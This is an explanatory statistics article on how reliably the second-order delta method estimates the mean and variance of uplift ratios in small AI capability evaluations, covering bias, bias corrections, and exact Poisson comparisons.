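# When the second-order delta method is reliable for ratios of success rates in AI capability evaluations

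## Why do capability evaluations report ratios, and what makes them uncertain?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what a person can do with its help. Some evaluations cover tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a biological attack. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they often state a result as a multiple of some baseline.

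Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts at a hard task, and the baseline, say an older model, succeeds in 3 of 20. The success rates are 45% and 15%, so their ratio is 3. This estimate is not very reliable. With one fewer baseline success the ratio would have been 4.5, and with one more it would have been 2.25. A standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 (a ratio of 1 means no improvement) to about 9.5.

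The uplift ratio is R = p1/p0, where p1 is the success rate of the model or the assisted group and p0 is that of the baseline. Medical statisticians call this the risk ratio. The two sample sizes are n1 and n0. The uncertainty in the ratio is usually estimated with the delta method, which approximates the mean and variance of the quotient from the means and variances of the two estimated rates. The approximation is good when those estimates are precise enough, which they may not be with 20 attempts per side.

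### What gets divided by what

Capability evaluations use at least three comparisons. The first compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people drafted plans for a hypothetical attacker and graders scored the plans. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the baseline is the internet because an AI model is useful to an attacker only to the extent that it beats the most accessible alternative.

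Other evaluators compare a new model with an old one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, which gives a ratio of 2.

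The third baseline is the human expert, and the ratio can depend heavily on whether experts or unassisted novices are the denominator. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with and without language models on biology questions. On one virology test, the assisted novices scored 0.277, the internet-only novices 0.051 and the experts 0.222, so the assisted novices scored 5.4 times as high as the internet-only novices and 1.25 times as high as the experts. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 0.492 and the experts 0.325, a ratio of 1.5.

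People use the word "uplift" loosely for these comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, the policy research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. A reader who sees "3× uplift" therefore has to find out what the denominator was before interpreting the number.

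### Ratio or difference?

Ratios are attractive because they fit into risk calculations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of three numbers: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the harm if it is. Multiplying any one of these numbers multiplies the risk by the same amount. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a success costs $5 million. The expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $1 million a year. A model that triples the chance of success raises the expected loss to $3 million, and the loss would triple whatever the values of the other two factors.

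*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to nine kinds of cyberattack and calls the rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift". Its uplift values come from human and simulated experts who judge what a benchmark score implies, not from dividing one trial result by another. But anyone who has a trial ratio will be tempted to use it as the uplift value, and any error in the ratio then changes the estimated loss by the same factor. For example, using a ratio of 3 when the correct value is 1.5 doubles the estimate.

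A ratio of success rates doesn't show the rates themselves. A ratio of 3 could mean 45% against 15%, or 0.3% against 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a reader could easily miss that accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, while the ratio of those two rates is about 3.5. Success rates of 45% and 15% correspond to odds of 9 to 11 and 3 to 17, so the odds ratio is (9/11)/(3/17) = 4.6, although the ratio of success rates is 3. The two measures are close only when success is rare in both groups.

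R also cannot exceed 1/p0, because no success rate can exceed 100%. With a baseline of 15% the largest possible ratio is 6.7, and with a baseline of 60% it is 1.7. Anthropic's upper threshold, a ratio of 5, has an alternative form, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", which reads most naturally as a difference in scores. The two forms coincide only at a baseline of 20% and an assisted score of 100%. A group with a lower baseline can reach a ratio of 5 with a difference smaller than 0.8, but if the baseline is above 20%, neither condition can be met, however good the model is.

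Ranking users by ratio can also put them in the wrong order of concern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that state programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. An increase from 2% to 6% is a ratio of 3 and a difference of 4 points, whereas an increase from 60% to 80% is a ratio of only 1.3 but a difference of 20 points.

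A difference is also easier to handle statistically than a ratio. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares models by subtracting one score from the other. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, and this formula still works when the baseline is close to zero. In a ratio, dividing by a baseline that small magnifies the errors in both scores.

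### The statistics of 9 in 20 against 3 in 20

A *success rate* is the share of attempts, questions or participants that succeed, here 9/20 = 0.45. The observed rate is an estimate of a true rate. Miller treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, so the true rate is the success rate over that whole population. For repeated runs of a single task, the true rate is the share of runs that would succeed if the evaluator could rerun the task forever.

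*Binomial sampling* is the simplest account of how the two come apart. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with the same probability, the count of successes follows the binomial distribution. With a true baseline rate of 0.15, the chance of exactly 3 successes in 20 is 1,140 × 0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷ = 0.24, where 1,140 is the number of ways to pick which 3 attempts succeed. So about three times in four the baseline would have produced some other count. With the model held at 9 successes, the ratio would have come out like this:

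| Baseline successes in 20 | Probability | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | undefined |
| 1 | 13.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 24.3% | 3 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 1.8 |
| 6 or more | 6.7% | 1.5 or less |

The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. For a success rate p with sample size n, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives √(0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.111 for the model and √(0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.080 for the baseline. (Graded scores that can fall between 0 and 1 need a different calculation, based on the spread of the scores.) The uncertainty of a ratio depends on the *coefficient of variation* (CV) of each rate, which is the standard error divided by the mean. The CV is 0.111/0.45 = 0.25 for the numerator and 0.080/0.15 = 0.53 for the denominator, so the baseline contributes most of the ratio's uncertainty despite its smaller standard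 error.

*Bias* is the average of an estimate over repeated samples minus the true value. A ratio of two observed success rates is biased even though each rate is unbiased, because underestimating the baseline rate raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the table, baseline counts of 2 and 4 average to 3, which would give a ratio of 3, but the ratios they produce, 4.5 and 2.25, average to 3.375. If the true rates are 0.45 and 0.15, the true ratio is 3. If the evaluator repeats the evaluation many times and discards the 3.9% of repeats in which the baseline never succeeds, the estimated ratio averages 3.83, a bias of 0.83.

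The true ratio is 3, but the estimated ratio is 3.83 on average. The second-order delta method approximates that average. Even when the approximation is accurate, the single ratio an evaluator calculates can be far from 3.

*Skewness* measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. The baseline count has a skewness of (1 − 2 × 0.15)/√(20 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.44. The estimated ratio, over the same repeats as before, has a skewness of about 1.6, because getting only one baseline success in 20 is not rare and typically yields a ratio near 9.

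A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a procedure that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the baseline, this gives 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or about −0.01 to 0.31. A rate can't be negative, which suggests the procedure is unreliable here. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains the true value. If the true rate is 0.15, the textbook interval contains it only when the baseline scores between 2 and 7 successes. The probabilities of those six counts add up to 0.82, so the interval's coverage is 82% instead of the stated 95%.

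The same failure occurs beyond the invented numbers. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of many sizes, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some of their textbook intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others had zero width. Good replacements exist for a single rate, such as the Wilson interval, which they recommend, but a ratio combines two rates and divides by the less certain one.

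### How small the samples are

Twenty attempts per side is a realistic example. AISI gave most models between 5 and 15 runs on its simulated network attack, and it based its estimates for the longest cyber tasks on six tasks of eight hours or more. Bowyer and colleagues list specialised benchmarks of similar size: 15 competition problems in AIME, 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-Bench, and an average of 55 examples per task in LiveBench. By Miller's calculation, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 1,000 questions.

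Studies with human participants are smaller still. Zhang and colleagues call earlier uplift studies, with 8 to 10 people, "extremely small", though 10 of their own 57 participants did all the multiple-choice and short written work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an uplift study in which 5 people, all coauthors, reproduced the results of 20 papers. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with 8 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is an exception, and was the largest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory at the time. Samples are small mostly because of cost. Experts have to write hard questions, and laboratory trials require supervised rooms, ethical review and weeks of preparation.

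*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a Los Alamos pilot that produced the same ratio as the invented case. On the first attempt, 3 of 5 participants with an AI model finished a three-day laboratory task, compared with 1 of 5 with only the internet, a ratio of 3. If one more person in the control group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.5. Over two attempts, the counts were 4 of 5 and 3 of 5, a ratio of 1.3.

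Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study lacked the power for statistical significance. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies at all, because people and settings vary too much, and that a rich description of where participants go wrong is worth more. That seems right for learning how a model helps people, but it is less useful to a developer who has set a threshold of 5 times, because a description can't be compared with a number. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) more modestly recommends that reports make clear what a small study does and doesn't have the power to show.

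### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which shrinks as samples grow. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the standard error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats statistical validity as one of several requirements. A study must also measure the right thing, attribute the effect to the right cause, and produce results that hold for other people and settings.

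The ratio also depends on how success is graded. In the Los Alamos pilot, one assisted participant finished on the first attempt but then failed the final chemical check for the product. If only participants who passed that check are counted, first-attempt successes in the assisted group drop from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5, against 1 of 5 in the unassisted group, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

Elicitation, meaning how much of a model's ability the test draws out, can also change the ratio. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Since newer models benefit more from a larger budget, the cap probably also understates the ratio of newer models' performance to older models'. When people use the models, they may not draw out all of that ability either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*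 found that 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting.

Limited realism is another source of uncertainty. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic calls its text-based trials much weaker proxies for the real thing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 classes one test of influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets in place of people.

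The baseline can also be biased if control participants get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that they may see AI-written answers in ordinary web searches or consult a chatbot after hours. Suppose the true success rates are 0.45 with the model and 0.15 without it, but one control participant in five uses the model and succeeds at the assisted group's rate. The control rate becomes 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.21, and the ratio drops from 3 to 2.1. Recruiting a thousand more participants would narrow the interval around 2.1 without removing the bias.

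## How are the formulas for the mean and variance of a ratio derived?

Sampling error is the part of a ratio's uncertainty that an evaluator can estimate from the counts alone. The delta method estimates this error by replacing the ratio x/y with a polynomial that is close to it near the two true rates, and taking the polynomial's mean and variance. Feiveson points out in *Explanation of the delta method* that the approximation is good only when the observed rates are likely to fall near the true ones.

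### Expanding x/y around the two means

Let X be the observed success rate of the model or assisted group, and Y that of the baseline. Their means over repeated samples, μx and μy, are the true rates p1 and p0, so R = μx/μy. A second-order Taylor expansion of f(x, y) = x/y starts from R, the value at the means, and adds one term for each first and second derivative:

| Derivative of x/y | Value at the means | Term in the expansion | Average of the term |
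|---|---|---|---|
| in x | 1/μy | (X − μx)/μy | 0 |
| in y | −μx/μy² | −μx(Y − μy)/μy² | 0 |
| twice in x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in x and y | −1/μy² | −(X − μx)(Y − μy)/μy² | −Cov(X, Y)/μy² |
| twice in y | 2μx/μy³ | μx(Y − μy)²/μy³ | μxVar(Y)/μy³ |

Suppose the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so that R = 1.5, and one evaluation produces 33 successes in 50 for the model and 17 in 50 for the baseline. The observed ratio is 1.941. The two first-order terms add 0.15 and 0.225 to R, which gives 1.875. The second-order terms add another 0.023 and 0.034, which brings the polynomial to 1.931.

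The last column of the table gives the mean. The errors X − μx and Y − μy average to zero, so the first-order terms vanish. The average of (X − μx)(Y − μy) is the covariance of X and Y, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, and the average of (Y − μy)² is the variance of Y. Adding up the column gives

mean of X/Y ≈ μx/μy − Cov(X, Y)/μy² + μxVar(Y)/μy³ = R[1 + CVy² − Cov(X, Y)/(μxμy)].

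For the variance it is usual to keep only the first-order terms. Squaring their sum and averaging gives

variance of X/Y ≈ Var(X)/μy² − 2μxCov(X, Y)/μy³ + μx²Var(Y)/μy⁴ = R²[CVx² + CVy² − 2Cov(X, Y)/(μxμy)].

Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* sets out the same derivation. Van Kempen, van Vliet and Duin (1995), in *Fluorescence Ratio Imaging*, arrived at the same two formulas for the ratio of two light signals in a microscope. If the two groups are independent, the covariance is zero, and the formulas shrink to R(1 + CVy²) for the mean and R²(CVx² + CVy²) for the variance. (Shared questions or shared control groups bring the covariance back.)

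The Carnegie Mellon derivation excludes discrete denominators that can equal zero, which rules out a count of baseline successes because the baseline group can fail every attempt. Strictly speaking, the average ratio therefore does not exist, and the formula approximates the average over those repeats in which the baseline succeeds at least once. The full Taylor series also converges only if the observed denominator is above zero and below twice its mean, as Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima (2011) note in *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis*, a paper on counting isotopes with a mass spectrometer. A baseline with a true success rate of 0.4 and 50 attempts practically never leaves that range. One with a true success rate of 0.15 and 20 attempts leaves it about 11% of the time, with either 0 or at least 6 successes.

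### Why the average ratio is too high

Noise in the numerator doesn't change the average ratio, because three extra model successes raise the ratio by exactly as much as three fewer lower it. This is why the second derivative in x is zero. Noise in the denominator raises the average ratio, as the baseline counts of 2 and 4 in 20 showed earlier. For example, if the model succeeds 30 times in 50 and the baseline's expected score is 20 in 50, baseline scores of 15 and 25 give ratios of 2.0 and 1.2, which average 1.6 instead of 1.5.

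*Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* (Ratsimalahelo, 2025) uses Jensen's inequality to show that a ratio of independent, unbiased estimates is too high on average. By this inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. It applies here because 1/y is *convex*, with a graph that gets steeper as y falls towards zero.

Ogliore and colleagues prove the same result using only multiplication. For a positive quantity z that takes several values, they multiply out the average of z times the average of 1/z. Each pair of different values a and b contributes a/b + b/a, weighted by the product of their probabilities. This sum would be exactly 2 if a and b were equal, but it is always more than 2 when they differ. For 15 and 25, it is 0.6 + 1.67 = 2.27. The product of the two averages therefore exceeds 1, so the average of 1/z exceeds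 1 divided by the average of z.

The example also shows the size of the effect. If the baseline is equally likely to be a fraction d above or below its mean, the average ratio is exactly R/(1 − d²), or about R(1 + d²) when d is small. This baseline's coefficient of variation is d, so R(1 + d²) is the second-order mean formula. With d = 0.25, the exact average is 1.6 and the formula gives 1.594.

Inverting the ratio doesn't remove the upward bias. The baseline's rate divided by the model's is also too high on average, because the model's rate is now the noisy denominator. Van Kempen and colleagues advise putting the quantity with the larger mean in the denominator, where it causes the least bias. An uplift ratio normally has the smaller mean there, since the baseline is expected to do worse.

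Averaging many ratios, each computed from small counts, gives a more biased estimate than dividing the total counts. Mass spectrometers count isotopes in cycles, and laboratories had usually computed a ratio for each cycle and averaged them. Ogliore and colleagues show that the relative bias of such an average is roughly 1 divided by the denominator's count in a single cycle, however many cycles there are. In the Krymka meteorite, the averaged ratios had suggested traces of extinct iron-60, which would be evidence of a nearby stellar source such as a supernova. When Ogliore and colleagues divided the total counts instead, the signal was no longer distinguishable from zero.

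An evaluator could make the same mistake by splitting 50 attempts per side into five batches of 10 and averaging the five ratios. At a true baseline rate of 0.4, each batch has only 4 expected baseline successes. The bias formula for success rates, derived next, gives a relative bias of about 15% for the averaged ratios, compared with 3% for the ratio from the pooled counts.

### The formulas for success rates

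For a success rate, Var(Y) = p0(1 − p0)/n0. Dividing by p0² gives CVy² = (1 − p0)/(n0p0), and n0p0 is the number of successes the baseline group should produce on average, m. The relative bias, meaning the bias as a fraction of R, is therefore

(1 − p0)/m,

and the relative variance, meaning the variance divided by R², is

(1 − p1)/(n1p1) + (1 − p0)/m.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts and the baseline in 20 of 50. The true rates are unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed rates, 0.6 and 0.4, which give a ratio of 1.5. The relative bias is 0.6/20 = 0.03, so the approximate mean is 1.5 × 1.03 = 1.545. The relative variance is 0.4/30 + 0.6/20 = 0.0433, so the standard error is 1.5 × √0.0433 = 0.312. If 0.6 and 0.4 are the true rates, the exact average ratio is 1.549, close to the approximation of 1.545.

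The bias does not depend on n1, the model's sample size. Extra runs of the model are often cheap, but raising n1 from 50 to 5,000 would leave the bias at 0.045 and reduce the standard error only from 0.312 to 0.26, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the baseline.

In this example the bias is small, about a seventh of the standard error. Ratsimalahelo gives a general bound that explains why. The bias of a ratio is exactly −Cov(Y, X/Y)/μy. Because a correlation is at most 1 in absolute value, the size of the bias is at most CVy times the standard error of the ratio, and here CVy is √0.03 ≈ 0.17.

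For 9 successes in 20 against a baseline of 3 in 20, the formulas give a mean ratio of 3.85 with a standard error of 1.76. The exact average was 3.83, but the agreement is partly luck because the expected number of baseline successes is only 3.

### Three uses of one name

Statisticians use "second-order delta method", or a similar name, for at least three procedures. The useful one for uplift ratios is the pair of formulas derived above, a second-order mean and a first-order variance. Although the two orders differ, both formulas keep exactly the terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n. A first-order mean would be R, with no information about bias, whereas a first-order variance already includes the main part of the spread.

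Official guidance on measurement has been moving towards the second-order mean. Wang and Iyer's *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* reports that the international guide to measurement uncertainty recommends a first-order expansion. A draft amendment to the guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), would require higher-order terms in the estimate itself when the nonlinearity is significant.

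The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. University of Western Ontario's *Moment Approximations* warns that the result can be negative if one of these terms comes from the first-order polynomial and the other from the second-order polynomial. In the 30-against-20 example, the first-order polynomial gives an average square of 2.348 and the second-order polynomial gives a squared average of 2.387, so the computed variance is −0.04.

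Other writers keep second-order terms in the variance too. For independent groups, Ratsimalahelo's version adds CVy²(CVx² + 2CVy²) to the relative variance, which raises the standard error in the example from 0.312 to 0.320. But this is the variance of the ratio after a bias correction, and the uncorrected ratio varies more. A polynomial that stops at second order leaves out part of the uncorrected ratio's variance, because a third-order term multiplied by a first-order term is as large as a second-order term squared.

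Ogliore and colleagues give both versions for Poisson counts, which arise when there is no fixed number of attempts. With expected counts of 30 and 20, the extra terms add 24% to the variance of the plain ratio and 8% to that of the corrected one.

The name "second-order delta method" also refers to a limit theorem unrelated to ratios of success rates. Under the ordinary delta method, a smooth function of a sample mean is approximately normal in large samples, with a spread proportional to the function's first derivative at the true mean. If that derivative is zero, the predicted spread is also zero and the result is useless.

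When the first derivative of g is zero at μ, McGill University's *Asymptotic Approximations and the Delta Method* and the lecture notes *Delta Method, Sufficiency principle* (2020) take one more term of the expansion. Multiplied by n, the error of g(X̄) then converges to σ²g″(μ)/2 times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom (the square of a standard normal variable). This applies, for example, to the square of a sample mean when the true mean is zero. The theorem is never needed for a ratio, because the ratio's derivative in x is 1/μy, which is never zero. A reader who looks up "second-order delta method" may well find this theorem first.

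### Correcting the bias

Since the average ratio is about R(1 + CVy²), we can correct the estimated ratio by dividing it by 1 + CVy². For independent groups, the result is *Beale's estimator*, which Ogliore and colleagues recommend when the bias of the pooled ratio is too large to ignore. Tin's estimator, which Ratsimalahelo derives by subtracting the estimated bias, multiplies by 1 − CVy² instead. For 30 successes against 20, each out of 50 attempts, both estimators give about 1.46.

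For success rates, dividing by 1 + CVy² is nearly the same as giving the baseline one extra success. If the baseline has k successes and an observed rate of k/n0, the correction amounts to replacing k with k + 1 − k/n0. In the example, the evaluator computes 30/20.6 instead of 30/20.

The sign of the bias correction is easy to get wrong. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide for online experiments at Microsoft, recommends an algorithm that adds the estimated bias to the ratio, although the second-order mean formula implies subtracting it. Adding it turns 1.5 into 1.545, and over repeated samples the corrected ratio would average about 1.6, roughly twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected ratio. The paper's simulations measured how often the intervals contained the true value, not the bias of the estimate, so they might not have exposed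 the mistake. The University of Western Ontario notes also contain a sign error, a minus in the final mean formula of the worked ratio example where the preceding line implies a plus.

Even with the right sign, the evaluator has to estimate CVy² from the same baseline results that made the ratio noisy. Van Kempen and colleagues acknowledge this for their own correction, which is unbiased only if the true means and variances are known. Ogliore and colleagues raise it as an objection to subtracting an estimated bias from an average of ratios, and advise starting with a less biased estimator. But even Beale's estimator depends on the observed denominator, which is harmless with hundreds of counts and much less so with three. The table shows what it does when the model has 9 successes in 20:

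| Baseline successes in 20 | Estimated ratio | Estimated CVy² | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.28 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.57 |

If the true rates are 0.45 and 0.15, the true CVy² is 0.283 regardless of the baseline's observed score. An evaluator who knew this value would divide every ratio by 1.283, and the average ratio would drop from 3.83 to 2.98, almost exactly the true value of 3. With the estimated CVy², the average drops to 2.60, so an overestimate of 0.83 becomes an underestimate of 0.40. The correction lowers the most extreme ratios, such as the 9, but it also lowers estimates that were already too low.

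With true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 50 attempts per side, the corrected ratio averages within 0.01 of the true ratio, 1.5. But the correction makes little practical difference, because it moves the estimate by about 0.04 when the standard error is 0.31.

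## How many baseline successes do the formulas need?

If the baseline rarely succeeds, the second-order mean formula needs about 10 expected successes and the first-order variance formula needs about 35. Both need fewer when the baseline succeeds more often. These thresholds apply to an average that leaves out some possible outcomes, because the full average of the ratio is not finite.

### Why the exact average does not exist

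There is always some chance that the baseline group fails every attempt, which makes the ratio infinite, or undefined if the model also fails every attempt. The ratio therefore has no finite exact average, however small that chance is. This holds even with a true baseline rate of 0.4 and 50 attempts, where the baseline group fails every attempt only about once in 120 billion repeats.

Ignoring this possibility, as the formulas do, is harmless if the chance of zero successes is tiny, but in small evaluations it often isn't. The chance is (1 − p0)^n0:

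| True baseline rate | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% | under one in a billion |

The chance of zero baseline successes is at most e^(−m), where m = n0p0 is the expected number of baseline successes. This is at most 5% when m is 3 and at most 0.7% when m is 5. In the Los Alamos pilot, 1 of 5 unassisted participants finished the task on the first attempt. If their true success rate was 20%, a repeat of the study would have a 33% chance of no baseline successes.

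Setting the zeros aside also changes what the average means. Take a baseline with a true rate of 5% and 20 attempts, so that m = 1. The repeats with at least one success are the ones in which the baseline did unusually well, and its observed rate in them averages 7.8% instead of 5%. This pulls the ratio down. Over those repeats the estimated ratio averages 23% less than the true ratio, whereas the second-order mean formula puts it 95% above. (An evaluator who does observe a zero can't simply discard the study, and needs an interval method that copes with it.)

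Treating the denominator as normally distributed doesn't solve the problem, because a ratio with a normal denominator has neither a mean nor a variance (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*). A normal variable can land arbitrarily close to zero, where the ratio becomes enormous. It is about half as likely to land between 0.001 and 0.002 as between 0.002 and 0.004, but the ratio is about twice as large in the lower band, so the two bands add about equal amounts to the average. There are infinitely many such bands above zero, and their contributions add up to infinity. The same thing happens just below zero with the opposite sign, so the mean is undefined.

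In the most extreme case, the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables with mean zero. Their ratio then follows a Cauchy distribution, and Franz notes that the average of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one.

A real denominator is usually much further from zero. If its coefficient of variation, CVy, is 0.1, zero is ten standard errors below the mean, and no simulation will ever produce a negative denominator. If CVy is 0.5, zero is only two standard errors below the mean, and 2.3% of simulated denominators are negative. Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, therefore calculates "practical" moments by assuming that the denominator never falls more than four standard errors below its mean. According to *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024), such substitute moments correspond to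 the usual rule for propagating measurement uncertainty. The delta method therefore approximates moments that, strictly speaking, don't exist, and the approximation is useful only if the outcomes it leaves out are rare.

### The average ratio when baseline success is rare

Let K be the number of baseline successes. If the two groups are independent, the average ratio is R times the *mean factor*, which is the average of m/K over the repeats in which K is at least 1. The mean factor would be 1 if the ratio were unbiased, and the second-order mean formula approximates it as 1 + (1 − p0)/m.

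When p0 is small, K approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of k successes is e^(−m)m^k/k!. *Inverse moments of univariate discrete distributions via the Poisson expansion* (2008) shows that if m stays fixed, the corrections to this approximation form a series in 1/n0. Under the Poisson approximation, the mean factor depends only on m.

To derive it, write 1/K as a sum:

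1/K = 1/(K + 1) + 1/[(K + 1)(K + 2)] + 2/[(K + 1)(K + 2)(K + 3)] + …

The numerators are the factorials 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. For K = 1, the terms 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, … add up to 1.

The Poisson distribution makes each term easy to average. Dividing the probability of k successes by k + 1 gives the probability of k + 1 successes divided by m. So the average of 1/(K + 1), counting only repeats with at least one success, is P(K ≥ 2)/m. The next term averages P(K ≥ 3)/m², and so on. Multiplying everything by m gives

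P(K ≥ 2) + P(K ≥ 3)/m + 2P(K ≥ 4)/m² + 6P(K ≥ 5)/m³ + …

Dividing this sum by P(K ≥ 1) gives the exact mean factor. If m is large, all the probabilities in the first few terms are close to 1, which leaves

mean factor ≈ 1 + 1/m + 2/m² + 6/m³ + …

The first two terms make up the second-order mean formula for a rare baseline, and the formula omits the rest. The exact Poisson average contains the exponential integral, whose standard expansion has the same factorials (MaRDI portal, *DLMF:6.12.E2*).

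Adding more terms helps only up to a point. The kth added term is the previous term multiplied by k/m, so the terms shrink while k is less than m and grow once k exceeds m. With m = 5, the exact mean factor is 1.289. The series gives 1.20 after the 1/m term and 1.28 after the 2/m² term, but the next two terms raise it to 1.33 and 1.37, and by the tenth added term it has reached 2.18.

The series diverges because we replaced the probabilities with 1. With m = 5, the term 24/m⁴ should be multiplied by P(K ≥ 6), which is 0.38. In later terms the probabilities fall towards zero fast enough to cancel the growth of the factorials, so the exact sum is finite. A series that approaches the right answer and then moves away is called *asymptotic*. With m = 20 the series is very accurate for many terms, but with m = 2 even the first added term overshoots.

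### How accurate the two formulas are

The table compares both formulas with exact Poisson calculations, which cover only the repeats with at least one baseline success. All results are multiples of the true ratio. The standard deviations include only noise from the baseline, as if the model's success rate were known exactly.

| Expected baseline successes (m) | Mean, formula | Mean, exact | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, exact |
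|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.153 | 0.707 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.289 | 0.447 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 1.100 | 1.130 | 0.316 | 0.505 |
| 20 | 1.050 | 1.056 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| 35 | 1.029 | 1.030 | 0.169 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

The mean formula is too high at 2 expected baseline successes and too low at 5, and it matches the exact value a little above 3. This is why it was so accurate in the earlier example of 9 successes in 20 against 3 in 20, where the expected number of baseline successes is 3.

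The mean formula is good enough for most purposes once the baseline has about 10 expected successes. At 10, it underestimates the bias by about a quarter, but the bias is only 13% of the ratio, while the standard deviation is 50%. By 20 expected successes, the error in the mean is under 1%.

At the top of the table, the exact standard deviation unexpectedly rises from 0.602 to 0.873 as m, the expected number of successes, increases from 2 to 5. Ignoring noise in the numerator, a baseline with at least one success can inflate the ratio at most m-fold, so the largest possible overestimate grows from twofold to fivefold. At m = 5, repeats with a single baseline success make up only 3.4% of the total but account for about 60% of the variance.

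That concentration also explains why the true standard deviation at m = 5 is almost twice the value the variance formula implies. The formula uses the slope of 1/y near the mean, but most of the variance comes from an outcome far from the mean, where the curve is much steeper.

### Why the variance formula fails sooner

Let D = (K − m)/m be the relative error in the baseline count. The ratio is then proportional to

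1/(1 + D) = 1 − D + D² − D³ + …

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice each covariance. The first-order formula keeps only the variance of D. The next corrections come from several pairs of terms, and one of them involves the cubic term D³. The table gives the leading part of each contribution, for a rare baseline count and for a normally distributed mean score:

| Part of the variance | Rare count | Normal mean score |
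|---|---|---|
| Variance of D | 1/m | CVy² |
| Covariance of D and D² | −2/m² | 0 |
| Variance of D² | 2/m² | 2CVy⁴ |
| Covariance of D and D³ | 6/m² | 6CVy⁴ |
| Total | 1/m + 6/m² | CVy² + 8CVy⁴ |

For a rare count, the two contributions that involve D² but not D³ cancel at order 1/m², so the entire correction of 6/m² comes from the cubic term. Calculating the variance of the full second-order polynomial therefore gives no improvement at that order.

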